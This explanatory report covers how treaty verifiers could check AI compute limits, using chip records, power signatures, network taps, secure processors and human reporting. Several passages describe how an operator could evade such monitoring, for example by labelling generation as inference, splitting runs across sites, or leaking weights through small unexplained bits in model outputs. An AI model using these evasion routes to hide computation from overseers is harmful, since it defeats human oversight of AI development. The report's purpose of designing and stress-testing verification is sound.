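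Weights are probably the strongest link, because they identify a run so well and are identical across copies that have just exchanged all their updates. A verifier could compare hashes of snapshots from different providers without learning anything about the models. But snapshots taken between exchanges would differ slightly, so their hashes would not match, and the verifier would have to compare the weights themselves on a trusted cluster.

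Splitting the model itself makes it harder to match machines in the same run. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor held only one of seven groups of layers, so no participant had the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues present this as a way to keep the model's value with its contributors. Shards from two machines in the same run may therefore have nothing in common, and the verifier needs snapshots from two that hold the same layers. Even those snapshots are only approximately equal, because the contributors average a small fraction of the weights at a time.

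Evidence from outside the chips can also link the parts of a training project. A run on thousands of small sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that inspectors who find one site may discover evidence there that leads to the rest. Rahman, who works at the same institute, expects whistleblowers to be highly effective against companies but not against states. Splitting the run across twenty cloud contracts would involve far fewer people but would leave invoices as evidence.

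### Inference that serves training

An operator can also divide a project by kind of work. Much of modern training uses text generated by a model, and generating that text is inference. The operator can honestly label those jobs as inference, and a perfect classifier would also classify them that way.

Developers train models on the outputs of models in at least three ways. A developer may have a model write synthetic data, such as practice problems with solutions, and train another model on them. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, which developers call rollouts.

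The share of operations spent on inference in such a project can vary widely. With the earlier figures of 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, inference accounts for a quarter of the operations if a developer trains once on every token of its rollouts. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every 6 of training, and the share rises to 77%. Distillation from a teacher ten times the student's size also gives 77%, because each token takes ten times as many operations to generate. Training several times on the same text lowers the share. These figures are calculated from the usual approximations, not measured in real projects.

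If 77% of a project's 10²⁶ operations don't change any weights, only 2.3×10²⁵ do. A rule that counts only those would put the project well below a 10²⁶ threshold, even if every operation is labeled correctly.

Generating rollouts is the easiest of these jobs to connect to training. The chips that do it need fresh weights as the model learns, so the weight hashes in their records would keep changing. Each new hash would match a version from the training job. A model that serves customers usually keeps the same weights for much longer. The verifier can make this comparison without access to the text if the chips log which weights they have loaded.

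In distillation and synthetic data generation, often only text passes from the job that generates it to the job that trains on it. Ten billion tokens of English take up roughly 40 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the transfer may not cause unusual network traffic. The verifier could search the training data for hashes of the generated text, but light editing would change the hashes. It would have to compare the texts themselves, so somebody would have to store what the model wrote for every customer.

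Searching private conversations intrudes on privacy more than any other method for joining records. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds significant problems under the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches when monitoring requires access to encrypted user data. A search through private conversations runs into these problems, which ownership records and hashes of weights mostly avoid.

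The two jobs may also belong to parties that don't cooperate. The AI company Anthropic argues that "distillation attacks", in which developers train on a rival's outputs without permission, have helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and is calling for tighter controls, so it isn't a neutral source. In a distillation attack, the company that runs the inference is serving what looks like a paying customer. It records and declares its work honestly, but it may not know what the outputs are for.

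A chip may sign the record of its work before anyone has decided to use that work for training. For example, a company can serve its customers in March and decide in June to train on their conversations.

### What a limit on training can cover

A rule that limits training and permits inference can count only the operations that change weights. This makes the rule easier to check, but less effective at limiting capability as developers move more of their work into generation. Rahman also cites research showing that extra computation when a model answers can replace some training, so an operator held below the threshold could partly make up the difference with permitted inference.

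The alternative is to count all the computation that contributes to a model. The EU's AI Act leans this way, since its recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. This total is closer to what regulators care about, but no chip can measure it, because whether a computation counts depends on what people later do with its outputs.

Tracing backwards from training would at least keep the task manageable, because there are far fewer large training jobs than inference jobs. For each large training job, the operator would list the models that wrote its data and estimate the operations they used. The verifier would check a sample of the entries against the inference records. The process would not involve customers' conversations unless someone trained on them. The operator could still understate the total by describing generated text as text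 it had bought or collected, and a data hash would not reveal the false description.

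## What monitoring of working computer centres has shown

Most of the results so far come from laboratory tests, simulations and cost models. But data centres monitor their chips every day to find faults, save electricity and bill customers, and some have caught people misusing the machines. In nearly all these cases, the site's owner wants the monitoring to work.

### What chips and cloud companies record in late 2026

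NVIDIA offers a free, optional service called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring its data-centre GPUs. The owner installs a program on each host to read the chips' counters and stream them to an online service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA stressed in its announcement that the software can only read data, and that the company's GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists far more readings than the nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments. The agent records how much traffic each chip exchanges with others over the fast links, which their classifier lacked. It also records how much of the time the tensor units are active, with separate figures for 16-bit, integer and double-precision work. These figures would help a verifier check which number format an operator used, which strongly affects how much hidden work is compatible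 with an energy reading. The list has no operation count, program hash or data hash. Reloading the GPU's driver resets the energy total to zero, so it can't serve as the running total that O'Gara and colleagues want.

The chip signs very little of this. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements of firmware and configuration from the chip, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values. Fleet Intelligence offers this check on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the attestation results include the chip's model and identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is switched off. None of them shows how the chip has been used, so a chip that passes could have been training a model or sitting idle for the past month.

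NVIDIA does not describe any signature on the usage readings themselves. The readings pass through the owner's host computer, and Monfared and colleagues warned that the owner could forge them there.

| Record | Who produces it | Does the chip sign it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard counters | Software on the host | No | Activity, memory, power, traffic |
| Attestation | The chip | Yes | Identity, firmware, configuration |
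| Cloud bill | The cloud company | No | Customer, type of machine, time |

Cloud companies usually charge for the type of machine and the time a customer reserves it, whatever the machine does. A bill for 1,000 H100s over 100 days therefore shows that the customer performed at most about 8.6×10²⁴ operations on them in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the EU threshold. The bill is probably accurate, because the customer would dispute an overcharge and the company has no wish to undercharge. There is no such check when a company trains on its own chips.

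Confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data so that the data centre's owner can't read them, makes detailed monitoring harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA disables the detailed performance counters in the full version of this mode because they could reveal what the chip is doing. Developers can use the counters only in a separate development mode. A treaty verifier also needs protection against the owner, but the mode is designed to protect the customer, who may also be the owner, and NVIDIA doesn't intend it to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

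Even attestation, which compares exact values, can produce false alarms. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue working normally. NVIDIA warned that this repair changes the measurements that attestation checks, and that older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate. A repaired chip could therefore fail attestation although nobody had tampered with it, and a verifier would have needed the manufacturer's explanation to tell this failure from an attack.

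### Recognising programs on supercomputers

Supercomputer centres often don't know exactly what their users run. Their job logs record a program's file name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out". In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs by their electricity use instead, so that administrators could notice misuse.

Researchers put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The servers had ordinary processors and no GPUs. The rack was in regular use, but the programs they tested were benchmarks, standard calculations that imitate scientific work. They ran each program 50 times and trained a random forest on the current, which the sensor recorded 120 times a second.

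Copos and Peisert rated the results with an F score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the classifier's identifications that are right. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then

*F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Six of the ten programs long enough to test had F scores above 0.85, and three of those had a perfect 1. A sorting program scored only about 0.28 because, although the classifier found all of its samples, only 17% of the samples given that label belonged to it. The classifier found only 3% of another program's samples, often confusing that program with one that drew a similarly steady current.

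A working rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings together, and accuracy fell as they added more. They still detected one demanding program with precision and recall of about 93% when ten others were in the background. This result is encouraging for detecting large training runs, which also draw a lot of power. But the extra jobs generally increased false alarms more than missed detections.

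Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, tested the approach on one IBM server with two processors, again without using GPUs. They measured its power at the wall socket while it ran six benchmarks, one at a time. The average F score was 98% when each program always ran in the same way, and 85% in a second test that used another version of the programs and varied the number of parallel parts in each. Accuracy improved when they treated each number of parts as a separate category. A verifier who records permitted jobs may need several recordings of each program, because a legitimate change in how it runs can alter its power use.

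### A year of jobs on Summit

The largest of these studies, *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024), analysed power readings from real jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit's job scheduler logged 1.6 million jobs in 2021, and its sensors produced 268 billion rows of readings.

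Karimi and colleagues averaged each job's power over ten-second intervals and calculated 186 features, most of which counted rises and falls of different sizes. A neural network condensed these to ten numbers per job, and a clustering program grouped jobs with similar numbers. The researchers then trained a classifier to assign each new job to a known group or mark it as unknown.

The groups describe shapes of power use and don't identify programs. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs fell into the same broad category, compute-intensive jobs with high power, so high power alone doesn't identify AI. The 119 narrower groups might separate the two fields better.

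Summit's jobs also varied widely. Karimi and colleagues gave the clustering program about 200,000 jobs, and only about 60,000 fell into the 119 groups. The rest were isolated cases or belonged to groups too small or too mixed to use. If that sample was typical, a verifier would have had to investigate about 3,000 jobs a day to cover every job outside the groups. New patterns also kept appearing, so the system includes a new search for groups every three or four months, and a person decides which to add.

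This variety would be a problem for Kimpson's signature check, though commercial AI sites may have less of it. Copos and Peisert cite findings that 10 to 50 applications make up 60–80% of the work at many supercomputer centres. A company that mainly serves a few models could well have an even more uniform workload, but a research laboratory probably wouldn't.

Archives like Summit's could help measure false-alarm rates over a whole year, far longer than Kimpson's test covered. But Summit's archive has only one reading a second, which would be too slow for the site-meter test described earlier.

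*Minos* (2026) reports that programs grouped together by their performance counters don't necessarily have similar patterns of power use. Two programs that look alike in one record may therefore differ in the other, so a verifier could benefit from having both.

Kimpson notes that all three studies of power signatures assume an operator who does not try to hide work. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded deliberate disguise from their study. These results can't be used to predict how often the same methods would catch an operator who does hide work. The lower detection rates in the adversarial laboratory tests are a better guide to that.

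### Detailed monitoring at low cost

A large fleet can be monitored in detail without slowing it down much. In *Penrose*, McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) wanted to show GPU designers how customers use their chips, because operators keep their existing profiling data in-house. They report that profiling every kernel makes programs two to ten times slower. Their system profiles only occasional kernels on each chip and combines the results from many chips.

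The GPU's driver receives a stream of kernels but not the name of the application that sent them. *Penrose* therefore identifies an application by its sequence of kernels, using a hash of each kernel's code. It treats two sequences as the same application if their estimated similarity exceeds 0.85, so it can still recognize an application after a small change that would completely alter an ordinary program hash.

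A simulation of 100,000 GPUs drew on measurements of 154 applications on 32 real GPUs. In the simulation, the system collected data on more than 99% of the applications within eight hours, with an average slowdown of 0.045%. One server costing about $6,000 a year could combine the results.

A verifier couldn't use *Penrose* as it stands. Participation is voluntary, and the encryption is designed to prevent anyone from learning who ran what. The method also depends on many users running the same applications, because it combines a few samples from each user into a full picture. A secret training program might run at only one site, although a large run there would still provide thousands of chips to sample.

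### Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining

The closest field experience with people who hide what they compute comes from cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn coins by calculating enormous numbers of hashes. The electricity is expensive, so some use other people's computers.

Copos and Peisert mention a 2014 case involving a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. The foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of computing time at two universities to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher may have tried to hide the activity by connecting through a site in Europe, and later said it was a test of the computers. Neither university had authorised such a test, and any unapproved use broke the rules, so they could reject this excuse without establishing the researcher's intent. Undeclared work would likewise break an agreement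 that required full declarations, whatever its purpose.

In 2020, several European supercomputer centres shut down after intruders broke in with stolen login details. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, reported that a group was using academic data centres for cryptocurrency mining and in at least one case had timed the work to avoid detection. Cases like these can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many miners went undetected.

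Researchers have measured detection rates by running miners themselves. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining Using HPC*, Gangwal and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title) of two ordinary processors. They covered the currencies mined by the ten largest pools and recognised mining almost perfectly from five seconds of readings. Later work extended detection to GPUs, for example by measuring their magnetic fields. Cloud companies also use detectors. Since 2022, Google has offered customers a tool that scans their virtual machines' memory from the hypervisor for signs of mining software.

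Cryptocurrency mining is easier to recognise than training. A cryptocurrency's rules fix the hash calculation, and a miner who changes it earns nothing. A detector can therefore look for a feature that the miner can't remove, much like the operating-system signatures described earlier. Training has no prescribed algorithm, so an operator can change the model, the optimizer or the number format and still get a useful model.

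A university or cloud company that finds a miner on its machines is the victim, and it can inspect the memory, question the user and close the account. A mistake does little more than annoy a customer. When the owner is the suspect, a verifier can do these things only if an agreement allows them, and a mistaken accusation could damage the agreement.

### The Volkswagen emissions tests

In the Volkswagen emissions case, the company under suspicion did control the machine, and accurate test readings misled regulators about emissions in ordinary driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up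 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Regulators needed both the road measurements and the power to withhold approval to get that explanation.

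For chip records, the case is a warning about checks that an operator can recognise while they are happening, such as short periods of detailed profiling and witnessed recordings of declared work. Continuous records are less exposed to this problem because they also cover ordinary operation.

Better measurements settled what the cars emitted because an emissions limit applies to a quantity that instruments can measure. But more measurements of the same kind might not show whether a chip was training a prohibited model, because permitted work can produce the same readings.

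### Sites under the suspect's control

None of the field studies involved a state running a prohibited project in its own data centre, so their accuracy figures can't be applied to that case. Such a state would have far more control than a supercomputer user or a cryptocurrency miner. It would choose the software, employ the technicians, supply the electricity and decide when inspectors could enter. It could also prepare for years and test ways of disguising its work on its own copies of the monitoring equipment.

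Cooperative sites can still supply figures that a verifier will need even when monitoring a hostile state. A company could run a proposed detector on its ordinary work for a year and report how often the detector raised an alarm, what caused each alarm and how long staff took to explain it. Those results would show whether the verifier had the resources to investigate every alarm, although the alarm rate would probably differ at a site doing different work.

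## Designs that combine several kinds of record

Because none of the records examined so far shows on its own what a chip was working on, several groups have designed systems that check one kind of record against another. Most of these systems start with the operator's declaration and test whether the declared work accounts for all of the chip's activity.

### Two goals for a verifier

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists for their study, set the verifier two goals. The first is to confirm that declarations are accurate and that the declared work obeys the rules. The second is to confirm that nobody ran a large undeclared workload at a known or hidden data centre. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

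An operator that wants to cheat will choose the method the verifier is worst at detecting. If a verifier catches 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the operator will build a hidden data centre, and the real detection rate will be about 30%.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on sites the verifier already knows, with less attention to finding hidden chips. The paper expects the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less computation. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the data centres Epoch has located from public sources hold only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size might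 be missed, yet at 40% of full speed it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. These designs therefore also depend on the supply-chain tracking described earlier.

### Approved models and network taps

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes a verification system for rival states. One of its example rules allows only AI models on an approved list, and each model must pass an agreed set of tests before anyone may use it. The verifier then checks that a listed model produced the outputs that left the data centre. Comparing a model with the list is mechanical, but it takes judgement to decide whether to approve a new model or whether somebody used an approved one for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect.

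The evidence would come from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device first removes places where the operator could hide messages by overwriting the free fields in each packet's header with random numbers and releasing packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, the operator and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The device then hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal to check that nothing else is leaking out.

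The operator stores the traffic itself. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers at the operator's site. There, machines belonging to each side rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs, compare the results with the recorded outputs, and release only the verdict.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks find at least one of them 96% of the time, regardless of the site's size. The operator might eventually be able to replace the sealed computers with zero-knowledge proofs. The forum version of Cankaya's paper, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, estimates that for a model with 13 billion parameters, an operator using 100 of its 200,000 GPUs to make proofs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. A day without failures would show, with 95% confidence, that no more than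 0.028% of the recorded requests were non-compliant.

Taps at the edge of a site don't show what happens inside it, so the operator could still train a hidden model but would have trouble getting the weights out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that re-runs, which have to tolerate rounding differences, leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained, and the operator could use those bits to smuggle out weights in the wording of ordinary answers. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would nearly eliminate this leak.

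*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes that leftover information the quantity to limit. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so if the re-run gives the recorded token a probability of 0.98, only 0.03 bits are unexplained, but at 0.5 a whole bit is. The verifier only has to show that little of value could have left the site, without classifying the chip's activity. This works well against theft of a large model, but less well against a hidden model that does useful work on site, because its conclusions might fit in a few kilobytes.

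Training is harder to monitor this way. Its traffic runs mostly between chips, on links that carry far more data, and Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all of them would require redesigning hardware next to the chips. The edge device is also unproven. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They also assume that guards and sensors block every other way for data to leave, including radio signals and power lines.

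### Links too slow for training

The verifier could also limit what the hardware can do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection could carry text but would be too slow for gradients. If the limit held, activity on those chips would be much less likely to be part of a large training run.

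Low-communication training weakens this argument. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 4 bytes per token, 128 chips need to send about one megabyte a second. Conventional training of the earlier 10-billion-parameter model requires sending 40 gigabytes after each batch, which would take 11 hours at that rate. With the methods used for Covenant-72B, the average falls to about nine seconds per batch. Commercial services also add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token they stream to customers, and a limit loose enough to allow that would cut the nine seconds to 0.2. An agreement would have to require operators to remove the packaging before the limit could slow training much.

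### A secure processor beside each chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a second, much simpler computer next to each AI chip. This guarantee processor, housed in an enclosure that protects against tampering, would monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules. Its design would be public so that both sides could look for back doors. In the strongest version, the chip's data would pass through the guarantee processor on their way to other chips, so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the chip's own records.

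Such a processor could supply much of what the hourly usage record lacks. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, work out which chips belong to the same run, and count the run's operations. It would then report only whether the run stayed within the limit, so the operator wouldn't have to reveal its code or weights. The agreed parties could jointly approve new checks as training methods changed. But the processor couldn't determine whether somebody would later train another model on text the chip generated.

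Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence of tampering is enough for checking past work. For promises about future work, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone forces it open, because an operator could otherwise openly break the enclosure and keep using the chip.

### Reading old records again

Cankaya's system separates collecting evidence from analyzing it, so a verifier can reanalyze old traffic with better software, as it could with stored counter readings. Traffic holds far more detail than counters, and a verifier can use it to answer questions that nobody thought of when the chips were running.

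At 200 bytes per token, the 200,000 GPUs in the earlier example would produce about seven petabytes of outgoing traffic a day. Cankaya and colleagues nevertheless expect storage to cost a negligible share of a data centre's budget. Delay is a bigger drawback. Cankaya notes that penalties have to come in time to deter anyone, and a secretly trained model may have been copied by the time better software finds it. New software also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one honest job in 10,000, an archive of a million honest jobs will produce 100 false alarms.

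### One hidden run and six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible evidence into six layers, each of which might eventually meet both goals on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

Suppose an operator declares that its 100,000 H100s are serving customers with an approved model, but secretly uses a tenth of their capacity for training. At 40% of full speed, the hidden run reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

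| Layer | What could give the run away | What could defeat the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | A program or a set of changing weights that fits no declared job | A hardware flaw or a back door |
| Network taps | Gradients between chips, or outputs the approved model can't reproduce | Links without taps, or training that needs little communication |
| Physical sensors | More energy or time than the declared work needs | Uncertainty about how much it needs |
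| Whistleblowers | A report from someone who knows about the run | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that conflict with each other or with the logs | Staff who know nothing or lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or stolen files | Effective secrecy |

An energy meter might miss this run, since nearly this much language-model work could have stayed hidden in the matched-energy test by Kimpson and colleagues. A signature check might still detect it.

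The human layers depend on how many people know about the run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 50 people knew and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting the run, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. With ten people, the chance would be 40%. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent, since an operator would choose them for loyalty and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

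Several of the layers share weaknesses, although they are described as largely independent. Taps and sensors both rely on re-running declared work, so a false transcript that passes the re-run could undermine both. All three technical layers need cameras, seals or guards to stop staff from moving chips and cables. A single closely guarded team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Two layers that each detect a run 70% of the time will together detect it 91% of the time if they fail independently, but only 70% if the same weakness defeats both.

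Combining technical and human layers probably helps more than adding another instrument, because an operator can't defeat a sensor alone. The operator needs people to find and exploit a flaw, and any of them might reveal the plan.

### How soon the parts could be ready

| Part | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
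| Whistleblower programmes | With relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Demonstration network tap | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years until older chips no longer matter | Petrie and Aarne |

These estimates assume that someone pays for the work and that manufacturers help where necessary. The longest is one to four years to change the chip designs, plus 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old. O'Gara and colleagues prefer equipment that can be added to existing chips, because every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without it.

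Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that many agreements could be verified even at short notice, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. They think inspectors' access can often substitute for immature technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that data-centre verification is possible within a few years, given serious effort and a data centre that both sides can verify. In April 2026 Ansari judged power monitoring, workload classification and physical inspection ready for use, but still placed on-chip operation counts, proof of training and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in the research stage.

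A design that is ready for use may still fail against a hostile operator. O'Gara and colleagues list three unsolved classes of attack: tampering with the meters, changing the pattern of work to fool a classifier, and dividing the work among sites. Baker and colleagues warn that, without much more research, operators could get around network taps and the chip's own security features as well as external sensors.

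### Classification as a supplement or a first warning

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on classifiers. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement because its results are too coarse to meet either goal. It might separate training from inference, but an agreement may permit one kind of training and prohibit another. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult against a state, though more feasible with temporary access to the operator's code.

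A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's paper would instead make classification the "backbone" of verification, using it as an early-warning system. Cloud companies already collect the necessary readings, and a verdict of "potentially training" would only need to trigger an inspection. The commenter disclosed having applied to join a project on detecting training, and so had a small stake in the argument. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly lists the division of computing between training and inference among what can be verified now or soon.

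The experiments support the early-warning role better than they support the UN's claim. Given the error rates above, a flag is a good reason to inspect a chip, but the absence of a flag means much less if the operator knows the classifier. Classification seems a sensible first step for a cloud company watching its customers or a treaty inspector deciding where to go first, but a clean result shouldn't count as proof of compliance.

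### How much assurance is enough

Cankaya applies the covert-adversary model to rival states. In this model, an operator won't cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is five times the gain, any detection rate above 20% is enough. Random checks, visible evidence of tampering and follow-up inspections could plausibly achieve that at a known site.

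A state might accept almost any penalty, however, if it expected a secret AI project to give it a decisive military advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is stricter. It requires operators to switch off chips when the available methods can't give sufficient assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved methods must then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

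Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors, chip records and re-runs to be technically sufficient at monitored sites, because shutdown is available as a last resort. But shutdown also stops permitted work, and they didn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. No technical layer yet offers near-certainty against a hostile owner, so a treaty that required it today would probably leave many chips switched off. A rule that only requires companies to report large runs can work with less certainty.

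### Secrets, delays and false accusations

All these designs put the operator's secrets at some risk, because the evidence includes weights, training data, code and customers' conversations, which rivals would like to steal. Sealed computers and yes-or-no verdicts reduce the risk, but a dishonest verifier's device could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately failed. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a regulator able to see and restrict everyone's computing could use that power for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work.

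Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level backing. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Exactly repeatable training still exceeds most of these limits, even with the cheaper 4-bit method.

Another commenter on Cankaya's paper objected that exact re-runs would burden new methods, because every component must behave repeatably, including libraries whose code the developer can't see, and any update could break this. Developers might then move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that most inference software already repeats exactly under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya agrees that verifying training is a different problem and suggests starting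 with inference.

The same commenter argued that false alarms weaken the case for deterrence. A cheater could let its violations be detected but keep them as rare as ordinary faults, and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing them. Cankaya recognises this danger, but also says that the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

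Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular case, demanding more intrusive checks, pausing the chips, and finally imposing partial penalties. For a violation on rented chips, they would look at who reported it. They would also suspect a cloud company or government that should have noticed the violation but stayed silent.

They leave open whether the investigator should be an international body or the rival state. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many countries and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. A rival has more reason to investigate thoroughly, but also more reason to use an alarm as a pretext for seeing secrets. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system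 for typical false alarms before relying on it, and to agree in advance how many faults are normal and what each side must disclose when there are more.
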